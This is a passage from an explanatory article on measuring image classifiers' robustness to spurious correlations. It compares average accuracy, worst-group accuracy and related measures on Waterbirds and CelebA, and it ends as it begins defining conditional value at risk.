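# Worst-group accuracy, conditional value at risk and the Brier score as measures of robustness to spurious correlations in image classification

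## How average accuracy hides failures on minority groups

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed set. Its quality is usually measured by average accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. In many photograph collections, some feature of the scene tends to appear with a label but does not determine it. For example, most ducks appear on water, so a classifier that detects water will find most of the ducks. Such a link is called a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on it can reach a high average accuracy while failing on the few images without that feature, such as a duck in a wood.

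Researchers use several measures to expose failures that average accuracy hides. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest accuracy over a set of predefined groups of images. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss on the fraction of cases with the highest losses. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Most classifiers give each image a probability for every class and predict the class with the highest probability. A loss is a number calculated from the prediction and the true label, and it is higher for worse predictions. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is one minus accuracy. Training needs a loss that varies smoothly with the probabilities, and the common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Suppose a classifier gives a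 picture of a mallard in front of a bamboo forest a probability of 0.8 for "landbird" and 0.2 for "waterbird". The zero-one loss is 1 and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If the probability for "waterbird" were 0.95 instead, the losses would be 0 and about 0.05.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The mallard in the forest could come from Waterbirds, a dataset for studying reliance on backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting each one onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They classed seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear against the matching background.

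The background here is the spurious attribute, meaning the misleading cue itself rather than its correlation with the label. A group consists of all images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Groups that are rare in the training data are minority groups. They are usually the ones in which the cue points to the wrong label.

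CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. The imbalance comes from the photographs themselves, which are not composites. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of images in each group, from which we can calculate each group's share.

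| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | 48.9% |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | 37.7% |
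| Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | 12.4% |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 | 0.9% |

The label frequencies in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) show that Waterbirds and CelebA are skewed in different ways. In Waterbirds, the background strongly predicts the label. Among training images, 98.4% of those with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. In CelebA, gender is much less informative about hair colour. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. Gender probably causes errors where hair colour is hard to judge, by making a model more likely to classify men as "not blond".

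Rudner and colleagues describe similar cues in chest X-rays, where the label can correlate with the patient's age, the patient's position during the scan or the font of the text on the image. They cite DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) on detecting COVID-19 from X-rays. If one font appears mostly on the X-rays of ill patients, a classifier can do well on images from the same source by recognizing the font. It will then tend to misdiagnose healthy patients whose images carry that font.

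### Average accuracy as a weighted sum

Let a_g be the accuracy on group g and w_g the share of test images that belong to the group. Average accuracy A is then

A = Σ_g w_g · a_g,

where the shares add up to 1. Nothing in this sum depends on the classifier except the group accuracies, and nothing in the group accuracies depends on how common the groups are. The same classifier can therefore have very different averages on different mixes of images.

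A classifier that labels Waterbirds images by background alone, "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, gets every image right in the two majority groups and 0% right in the two minority groups, landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Its average accuracy is (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 95.0%, on the training mix. On the test mix it is (2,255 + 642) / 5,794, or 50.0%. If the test set had the same mix as the training set, the classifier's average accuracy would be high despite its complete failure on the minority groups.

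Errors on a group can lower average accuracy by at most that group's share of the test set. Blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 CelebA test images, so a classifier that gets every one of them wrong can still score 99.1%. Even a classifier that labels every image "not blond" scores 86.7%.

A classifier can misclassify every image in a group with share w and still have an average accuracy as high as 1 − w. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so with those shares only an average above 98.8% would prove that a classifier gets any of them right. In the comparison by Rudner and colleagues, the baseline with ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, but its average of 98.1% would not rule out total failure on waterbirds on land.

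### The adjusted average

Waterbirds papers seldom report the plain test average because the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split the test landbirds evenly between the two backgrounds, and did the same with the waterbirds, because a test set with the training proportions would have held too few minority images for a stable estimate. They could do this only because they composed the images themselves. To get an average for the training mix, they compute the adjusted average, which weights the accuracy on each test group by that group's share of the training set.

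The difference can be large. Take a classifier with invented accuracies of 99% on landbirds over land, 85% on landbirds over water, 60% on waterbirds over land and 95% on waterbirds over water. The adjusted average is

0.730 × 99 + 0.038 × 85 + 0.012 × 60 + 0.220 × 95 ≈ 97.1%.

With the test shares the same four accuracies give

0.389 × 99 + 0.389 × 85 + 0.111 × 60 + 0.111 × 95 ≈ 88.8%.

A reader who mistakes the adjusted average for the share of test images labelled correctly will overrate the classifier by more than eight points. For the background-only classifier, the adjustment raises the average from 50.0% to 95.0% because it restores the training weights, which hide the failure. LaBonte and colleagues and Rudner and colleagues both use this adjustment. In CelebA, the groups' test shares are close to their training shares, so the choice of weights matters little.

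### Why ordinary training leaves the failures in place

Ordinary training uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over the training images. This average again weights each group's mean loss by the group's share of the training images. Waterbirds has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land, a ratio of about 62 to 1. A parameter change that lowers the mean loss on the large group by 0.01 therefore reduces the average loss even if it raises the mean loss on the small group by 0.6. Relying on the background is a change of this kind whenever the background is easier to learn than the bird's shape.

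Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) trains a model to minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss. This is equivalent to minimizing the loss under the least favourable mix of the groups, because a weighted average of group losses is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The method requires a group label for every training image, but not for the images the model later classifies.

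Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each method in three settings: standard training until the network fitted the training data, training with a strong penalty on large parameter values, and training stopped after a single pass through the data. Each cell of the table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy on the test set, in per cent. The Waterbirds averages are adjusted.

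| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |

The early-stopped Waterbirds models have average accuracies within 0.6 points of each other, but their worst-group accuracies are 79 points apart. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised the ERM model's average accuracy by one point but lowered its worst-group accuracy by more than three. Selecting the CelebA model with the highest average accuracy would mean choosing this one, which misclassifies most of the images in its worst group.

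The first row complicates the account of ERM as a trade between groups. Under standard training, the network classified nearly every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, so there was almost no training loss to trade. It failed on minority groups only when tested on new images. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to uneven generalization: the gap between training and test accuracy is much wider for some groups than for others, and small groups are more prone to overfitting. Group DRO could do little here because training loss was already close to zero even on the worst group, and on CelebA it made no difference.

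In the other two settings, the network could not fit every training image, and the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy already appears in the training data. With the strong penalty, the ERM model for Waterbirds had 97.6% average accuracy on its training images but 35.7% on the worst group. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 97.5% on its worst training group and kept most of that accuracy on the test set.

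### The gap in large pretrained models

The networks in these experiments started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Many current classifiers start instead from vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web. CLIP's image and text encoders map pictures and captions into a shared space. To classify a picture without further training ("zero-shot"), the user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model picks the caption closest to the picture in that space. Since such a model was not trained on the 4,795 skewed images of the Waterbirds training set, one might expect the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy to close.

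Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP, the smaller ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-L/14, in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (CVPR 2025). They used each model zero-shot and with a linear classifier that they trained by ERM on top of the frozen image encoder. Each table cell gives average and worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot | 92.4 / 54.2 | 88.0 / 55.0 |
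| CLIP ResNet-50, ERM on top | 93.5 / 7.9 | 94.7 / 11.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 88.2 / 26.5 | 85.9 / 27.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ERM on top | 97.6 / 65.9 | 94.7 / 28.3 |

Training on Waterbirds raised the smaller model's average accuracy by 1.1 points but cut its worst-group accuracy by 46 points. The larger model improved on both measures, but it still misclassified more than 70% of the worst group on CelebA. The encoders seem to retain the information needed for a better result. Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier, using a method that infers the groups, and brought ViT-L/14 to 87.2% on the worst Waterbirds group and 90.4% on the worst CelebA group. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also varies by dataset. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs indoors and outdoors, the same model reached 96.2% on average and 93.2% on the worst group without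 any training.

The problem persists in newer encoders. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports zero-shot results on Waterbirds for SigLIP 2, a later model than CLIP with a different training objective. SigLIP 2 scores 72.4% on average and 50.9% on the worst group, compared with 74.5% and 51.3% for a CLIP model of comparable size. These averages are much lower than those of Zhu and colleagues, but the two sets of results should not be compared directly, because they come from different CLIP weights and the averages may count the groups in different proportions. Zaazou and Thomas also offer a possible explanation, based on 300,000 images made by pasting objects onto backgrounds. The encoding of such an image is close to the sum of the encodings of its object and its background, more so for SigLIP 2 than for CLIP, so the background remains a separate component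 of the representation that a classifier can use.

The cause of a model's errors can be misidentified. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced CLIP's errors on the CounterAnimals benchmark to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar classes. The benchmark's own paper had attributed them mainly to backgrounds. Waterbirds is less open to this objection because its makers assigned the backgrounds themselves.

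*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the widest survey so far, with 194 public models, all tested zero-shot. Besides CelebA, it uses UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the type of car (urban or country) correlates with two spurious attributes, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car type, background and second object form eight groups. Two models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. This comparison is relevant to the common practice of choosing a model by its ImageNet score, but it does not measure a gap within one test set, because ImageNet accuracy is an average over a different task.

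Across all 194 models, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.68 on CelebA and only 0.27 on UrbanCars. The number of parameters was even less closely related to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in the size of the image encoder, the larger ones gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.2 on the worst UrbanCars group, though the individual comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses. The training data mattered more. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

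## Worst-group accuracy and its limits

With a_g again standing for the accuracy on group g, worst-group accuracy is

WGA = min_g a_g.

Unlike average accuracy, worst-group accuracy (WGA) does not depend on the groups' shares of the test set. It is also the lowest average accuracy that any mix of the same groups could produce, so a classifier with a WGA of 80% will average at least 80% on every mix, provided the distribution of images within each group stays the same.

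### Related measures

Several other measures are calculated from the same group accuracies or from similar quantities. The table gives their values for the invented Waterbirds classifier from the previous section, which has group accuracies of 99%, 85%, 60% and 95%.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Lowest group accuracy | 60.0% |
| Gap | Average accuracy minus WGA | 37.1 points (training mix), 28.8 points (test mix) |
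| Group-balanced accuracy | Unweighted mean of the group accuracies | 84.8% |
| Accuracy where the cue misleads | Accuracy on all test images whose background points to the wrong label | 79.5% |
| Worst-class accuracy | Lowest accuracy over the classes | 77.5% (test mix), 93.2% (training mix) |

The gap measures how unevenly a classifier performs across groups, but not how accurate it is. A classifier with 60% accuracy on every group has a gap of zero.

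Seo and Han (2024) call group-balanced accuracy "unbiased accuracy" in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call it "adjusted accuracy" in *Change is Hard*. Adjusted accuracy is easy to confuse with the adjusted average from the previous section, which is 97.1% for this classifier.

Images on which the cue misleads are often called bias-conflicting samples, as in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024). Pooling them can hide low accuracy on the worst group. In the Waterbirds test set, 78% of these images are landbirds over water, so the pooled accuracy of 79.5% is much closer to the 85% on landbirds over water than to the 60% on waterbirds over land.

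Worst-class accuracy requires only class labels, but it depends on the mix of groups within each class. In the training mix, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so accuracy for the whole class is 93.2% and barely reflects the failure on land.

### WGA and the strength of the correlation

If WGA measures the harm done by a spurious correlation, it should fall as the correlation gets stronger. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Waterbirds in *Attention IoU*. They built training sets in which between 50% and 100% of the birds had the matching background and trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on each. The test set was balanced throughout. Mean WGA fell from 0.81 at 50% to 0.21 at 100%.

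Serianni and colleagues also measured how closely the image regions that influenced the prediction matched the outline of the bird, on a scale from 0 to 1. This overlap score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, which supports the view that the networks lost accuracy because they relied more on the background. Worst-group accuracy fell by 74% and the overlap score by 42%, although the researchers describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional.

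At the 50% setting, the background contains no information about the label, yet the networks still misclassified 19% of the worst group. Those errors must have other causes, such as birds that are hard to recognize. A WGA below 100% is therefore not in itself evidence of a spurious correlation. As the correlation grew, the standard deviation across the 20 networks rose from 0.02 to 0.10, so a single training run is weak evidence about a strongly biased setting.

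Worst-group accuracy does not identify the cause of a failure. Serianni and colleagues describe three ways a classifier could fail on landbirds over water. It could use the whole background, or one object that often appears there, such as a boat. It could also use the bird itself but fail because the landbirds over water are in flight and look smaller. All three can produce the same worst-group accuracy, but removing the background would not help in the third case.

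### Typical scores

Three recent papers give an idea of current results on Waterbirds and CelebA. Each proposes a new training method and compares it with older ones:

- Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extend Group DRO to allow for changes within groups.
- Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalize a network for relying on the directions in its feature space that separate, for example, waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. Their method is called SCER.
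- Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, repeatedly split the training images into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and give each part its own classifier. Their method is called NCT.

The table also includes DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on group-balanced data, and ExMap, which infers groups by clustering maps of the influential image regions. Each cell gives average accuracy, then WGA, in per cent.

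| Source and method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues: ERM | None | 97.3 / 62.6 | 94.9 / 47.7 |
| Jo and colleagues: Group DRO | Training set | 92.7 / 90.6 | 92.6 / 89.3 |
| Jo and colleagues: new method | Training set | 92.6 / 90.8 | 92.7 / 90.4 |
| Park and colleagues: ERM | None | 84.1 / 69.1 | 95.1 / 62.6 |
| Park and colleagues: Group DRO | Training set | 88.8 / 78.6 | 91.4 / 89.0 |
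| Park and colleagues: SCER | Training set | 92.1 / 91.2 | 92.7 / 91.4 |
| Garg and colleagues: ERM | None | 97.3 / 63.3 | 95.7 / 40.3 |
| Garg and colleagues: DFR | Validation set | 96.7 / 92.1 | 91.1 / 86.9 |
| Garg and colleagues: ExMap | None | 96.0 / 92.5 | 91.8 / 84.4 |
| Garg and colleagues: NCT | None | 92.8 / 88.0 | 88.4 / 86.1 |

The best methods reach a worst-group accuracy of 91% to 93% on each dataset. This is a few points higher than in the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, where Group DRO with early stopping reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

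Papers report different worst-group accuracies for the same method. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scores 90.6% in a table by Jo and colleagues but 78.6% in one by Park and colleagues, who took the figure from Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Differences in training and in how the final model was chosen probably explain much of this gap. A new method's lead over an old one is therefore hard to interpret unless the same team tuned both with equal care. Garg and colleagues, for example, copied every Waterbirds and CelebA figure except their own from earlier papers.

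### Sampling error

The worst group is often one of the smallest, which makes its accuracy the least certain. If a classifier has a true accuracy p on a group and the test set contains n images from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of measured accuracy is 3.0 points on the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set and 1.6 points on the 642 waterbirds over land in the Waterbirds test set. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so if a model's measured accuracy on blond men is 80%, the interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%. Reducing the standard error to one point at the same accuracy would require 1,600 images.

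Each photograph of a blond man contributes 0.56 points to the group's accuracy. If blond men are the worst group for both methods, the gap on CelebA between Group DRO (89.3%) and SCER (91.4%) is about four photographs. Comparing methods on the same test images can be more precise than either score alone, since only images that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Published tables rarely allow this comparison because they give totals rather than results for each image.

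The error margins in these tables measure variation between training runs. Park and colleagues, for example, report 91.4 ± 0.1 for SCER on CelebA. Every run is tested on the same 180 worst-group images, so repeating the training does not reduce the error that comes from having so few images. At this accuracy, the standard error from that source is about 2.1 points.

Garg and colleagues allow for sampling error in their training procedure. They estimate worst-group accuracy on groups that the model has inferred, and they accept a further split of the data only if the new estimate is no more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. With a best estimate of 80% and 180 images in the worst group, the tolerance would be 5.8 percentage points.

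### Why the minimum is biased downward

Sampling error also makes WGA too low on average, even though each group accuracy is right on average. Suppose two groups both have a true accuracy of 80%, and sampling error makes each measured accuracy either 77% or 83% with equal probability. There are four equally likely outcomes. The lower score is 77% in three of them and 83% only when both groups are lucky, so the expected WGA is

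(3 × 77 + 83) / 4 = 78.5%.

Suppose four groups each have a true accuracy of 80%, so the true WGA is also 80%. If sampling error makes each group equally likely to measure 77% or 83%, independently of the others, the lowest measurement is 77% in 15 outcomes out of 16, and the expected WGA is 77.4%. The minimum selects the group whose sampling error lowered its accuracy most, and adding groups makes a low measurement more likely.

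The bias in WGA depends on how close the group accuracies are. It is almost zero for an ERM model that scores 40% on blond men and far higher on all other groups, because sampling error will not change which group is worst. If a robust method instead has a true accuracy of 90% on all four CelebA groups, its expected WGA is about 88.9%, given the actual group sizes and normally distributed errors. WGA therefore slightly understates the success of methods that equalize accuracy across groups.

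Choosing between models introduces a bias in the other direction. If a researcher trains many models and keeps the one with the highest WGA on the validation set, chance has probably raised that model's score, which will tend to be higher than its true WGA. Measuring WGA on a separate test set avoids this bias.

### The need for group labels

WGA can only be calculated if someone has labelled the spurious attribute in the test images. Le and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the cue in advance and paying for annotation. People cannot label some cues because they cannot see them, such as the spatial frequency patterns that image classifiers can rely on. A high WGA on groups defined by gender also does not show that a classifier is robust to spurious correlations with age or beards, two other CelebA attributes that Le and colleagues examined as possible spurious cues.

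Many methods that train without group labels still need them on the validation set to choose the training settings and when to stop. Yang and colleagues investigated whether other selection criteria could replace these labels. Their benchmark covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images and text, with over 10,000 trained models. On six of the datasets, they compared the test WGA of the model chosen by each criterion with the best WGA reached at any point in the same training run. The table shows the average loss in points for each criterion.

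| Criterion on the validation set | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy works well here as a substitute for WGA, even though it uses no information about the spurious attribute. This is probably because many of these datasets have a rare class, and a model that neglects this class also does badly on the minority group within it. Worst-class accuracy is a weaker substitute on CelebA, where men make up only 6.8% of the blond test images, so it mostly measures accuracy on blond women. It also doesn't measure how large the remaining failure on the worst group is. A researcher can use it to select a model without group labels, but still needs those labels to report WGA.

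### The trade-off with precision

A group accuracy is a form of recall, the share of a class's images that the classifier correctly identifies. It does not measure precision, the share of the images assigned to a class that belong there. Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher WGA tended to have higher group-balanced accuracy but lower worst-case precision.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) can rise while precision falls, as an invented example with the CelebA test counts shows. Classifier A correctly labels 40% of the 180 blond men (72) and wrongly labels 1% of the 7,535 non-blond men (about 75) as blond. Its precision among men is 72 / 147, or 49%. Classifier B, which labels men blond more readily, correctly labels 90% of the blond men (162) but mislabels 7% of the non-blond men (about 527). Its precision among men is 162 / 689, or 24%. If no other group has lower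 accuracy under either classifier, switching from A to B raises WGA from 40% to 90% but roughly halves precision among men.

Whether a higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) is an improvement depends on the use. In medical screening, a model with a high WGA could miss few patients in any group but produce so many false alarms that doctors stop trusting it. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about chest X-rays and recommend reporting other measures alongside WGA.

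### Rescaling the class scores

The same mechanism can raise WGA without changing what a network has learned. After training, Seo and Han multiply each class score by a fixed factor for that class and predict the class with the highest product. If a portrait has a score of 0.3 for "blond" and 0.7 for "not blond", factors of 3 and 1 give 0.9 and 0.7, which changes the prediction to "blond". They choose the factors that maximize WGA on a validation set with group labels.

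A second version groups the validation images into 20 clusters by their features and sets separate factors for each cluster. Each test image gets the factors of its nearest cluster. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) in per cent. Class reweighting means training with more weight on images of the rarer class.

| Dataset and method | No scaling | One set of factors | Factors for each cluster |
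|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ERM | 34.5 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| CelebA, class reweighting | 70.6 | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 88.4 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 76.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 |
| Waterbirds, class reweighting | 76.1 | 79.4 | 88.2 |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 88.0 | 89.1 | 90.8 |

On CelebA, two scaling factors raise the WGA of an ordinary ERM model by 48 points. Class reweighting leads ERM by 36 points when neither is scaled, but this lead disappears when both are. The same happens with JTT, a method that retrains a network with extra weight on the images that a first network misclassified. JTT scores 75.1% without scaling and 82.9% with it. Much of the apparent gain from these methods on CelebA therefore comes from predicting "blond" more often. Group DRO still leads scaled ERM by about seven points, which suggests that it also changes what the network learns.

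A single set of factors helps less on Waterbirds, probably because the two backgrounds cause opposite errors. Raising the score for "waterbird" reduces errors on waterbirds on land but increases them on landbirds over water. A different set of factors for each cluster can correct both errors if the clusters separate the two backgrounds.

Scaling usually lowers average accuracy. Seo and Han also report an average accuracy of 95.8% for scaled ERM on CelebA, but with factors chosen to maximize the average. No single version of the model has both this average and the WGA of 82.8%. The method still needs group labels, though only a few. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, about 200 images, mean WGA was 79.2%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 10.3 points.

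Seo and Han propose robust coverage, which compares methods independently of the scaling. For each minimum level of average accuracy, they find the highest WGA that any choice of factors can reach, then average these values over all levels. With one set of factors on CelebA, ERM has a coverage of 83.0, JTT 77.3 and Group DRO 87.3. JTT's WGA without scaling was more than twice that of ERM, but by this measure JTT offers worse trade-offs between average accuracy and WGA.

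### Shifts inside a group

A group's accuracy is an average, so it can hide a failure on part of the group. Suppose 10% of the blond men in a test set wear glasses, and a classifier labels 40% of these and 95% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy on blond men is 89.5%, which would be a good WGA on CelebA. If most of the blond men in the images it is later used on wear glasses, its accuracy on blond men will be far lower.

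Jo and colleagues tested this kind of change by removing all blond men with glasses from the CelebA training set and all blond men without glasses from the test set. The definitions of the four groups stayed the same. The WGA of Group DRO fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. PDE, a method that begins training on a group-balanced subset and gradually adds more images, had the highest WGA on the original data, but its WGA fell from 91.0% to 56.3%.

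The accuracy of their own method fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%. During training, the method shifts the features of each image in the direction that increases the loss, within a fixed distance that is larger for small groups. The network therefore has to classify variations on the few blond men in the training set as well as the original images.

The effect was weaker on Waterbirds. The researchers trained on data in which the only waterbirds over land were waterfowl, then tested on seabirds. Two of the methods lost 6 to 10 points, but Group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly above its 90.6% on the original data. Jo and colleagues attribute the higher score to three mislabelled species in the original dataset. With corrected labels, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the unshifted data, so the shift lowered its score by 2.4 points. How much a standard WGA overstates robustness evidently depends on which part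 of the group is missing from training.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

A benchmark in this field pairs a dataset with a measure, usually WGA. It is meant to show which method works best, so different benchmarks should rank methods similarly. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that they often do not. They compared the published WGA scores from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues across datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of photographs with 60 classes and six contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

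They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should produce unequal group accuracies. Bell and colleagues measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies of an ERM model.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should receive different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of WGA across 22 methods.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree most with those in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

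For the third criterion, they need a measure of that difficulty, K. They train one model by ERM and another with weights that give small groups more influence. K is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the reweighted model assigns to the correct labels in the worst test group, divided by the probability that the ERM model assigns to them. A high K means the spurious correlation is a major source of difficulty. Convergent validity is the rate at which the correlation between two benchmarks' scores falls as the difference in K grows.

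The table gives results for image datasets with a score on every criterion, except for one set of coloured digits. ImageNetBG tests recognition against changed backgrounds. The researchers made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, which uses photographs from Asia and Europe. The continent is hard to tell from the Animals vs. Plants photographs, so there is no usable cue.

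| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

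Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three criteria and Animals vs. Plants fails the third. Waterbirds and CelebA pass, although the researchers argue against using CelebA as a benchmark because its binary gender labels could harm people they do not fit. The boundary between passing and failing is partly a matter of judgement. MetaShift passes with a discriminative power of 2.95, not far above ImageNetBG's 2.16.

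The evidence for the contrast between Waterbirds and NICO++ is weaker than it looks. NICO++ has 17,483 test images in up to 360 groups, an average of about 49 per group. At an accuracy of 35%, the standard error on 49 images is 6.8 points, which is larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation between methods that Bell and colleagues report. When Yang and colleagues train without group labels, several methods score exactly 33.3% on NICO++, and one scores exactly 25.0% in all three runs, which suggests that the worst group contains very few images. In the same set of results, DFR has the highest WGA on both Waterbirds and NICO++.

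For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tested this on eight datasets against choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones. Using the closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight. Most of the gains were under two points, and on MetaShift the recommended method scored 72.3%, against 80.0% for the best alternative. The approach also requires group labels, because calculating K requires knowing the worst group.

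### The confidence of errors

All the measures in this section count a prediction as right or wrong. If the classifier gives a blond man a probability of 0.49 for "blond", the error lowers WGA by exactly as much as if it had given him 0.01. Multiplying the "blond" score by 1.05 would correct the first error, but correcting the second would take a factor of more than 99.

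## Conditional value at risk over single images

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the fraction α of test images with the highest losses. Calculating it doesn't require dividing the images into groups. If the loss depends on the predicted probabilities, a confident error raises CVaR more than an error in which the wrong class is only slightly more probable than the right one.

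### From portfolios to classifiers

CVaR comes from finance, where the loss is the money that a portfolio may lose over some period. The older measure, value at risk (VaR), is the amount that the loss will not exceed with a given probability, such as 95%. Regulators wrote VaR into industry rules, but it does not measure how bad the remaining 5% of outcomes are. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proposed minimizing the average loss in those outcomes instead. This average already had names such as mean shortfall and tail VaR, and is also called expected shortfall. Rockafellar and Uryasev contributed a formula that makes it easy to minimize, because a computer can search for the best portfolio without first finding the VaR of each candidate.

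The 1999 paper assumes that losses vary continuously, so that no single value has a positive probability. A test set violates this assumption because it contains a finite number of losses. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the definition and the formula to such cases, and the calculations below use this version.

Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, traces the use of CVaR in statistical learning back at least to Takeda and Kanamori (2009). Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) later trained models with a related objective to help minority groups that the data did not identify. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed faster algorithms for minimizing CVaR in training and tested them on datasets as large as ImageNet. CVaR can also measure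 how a trained classifier performs, which requires only its losses on a test set.

### Three equivalent definitions

Suppose a classifier has these losses on ten test images:

0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.49, 0.81.

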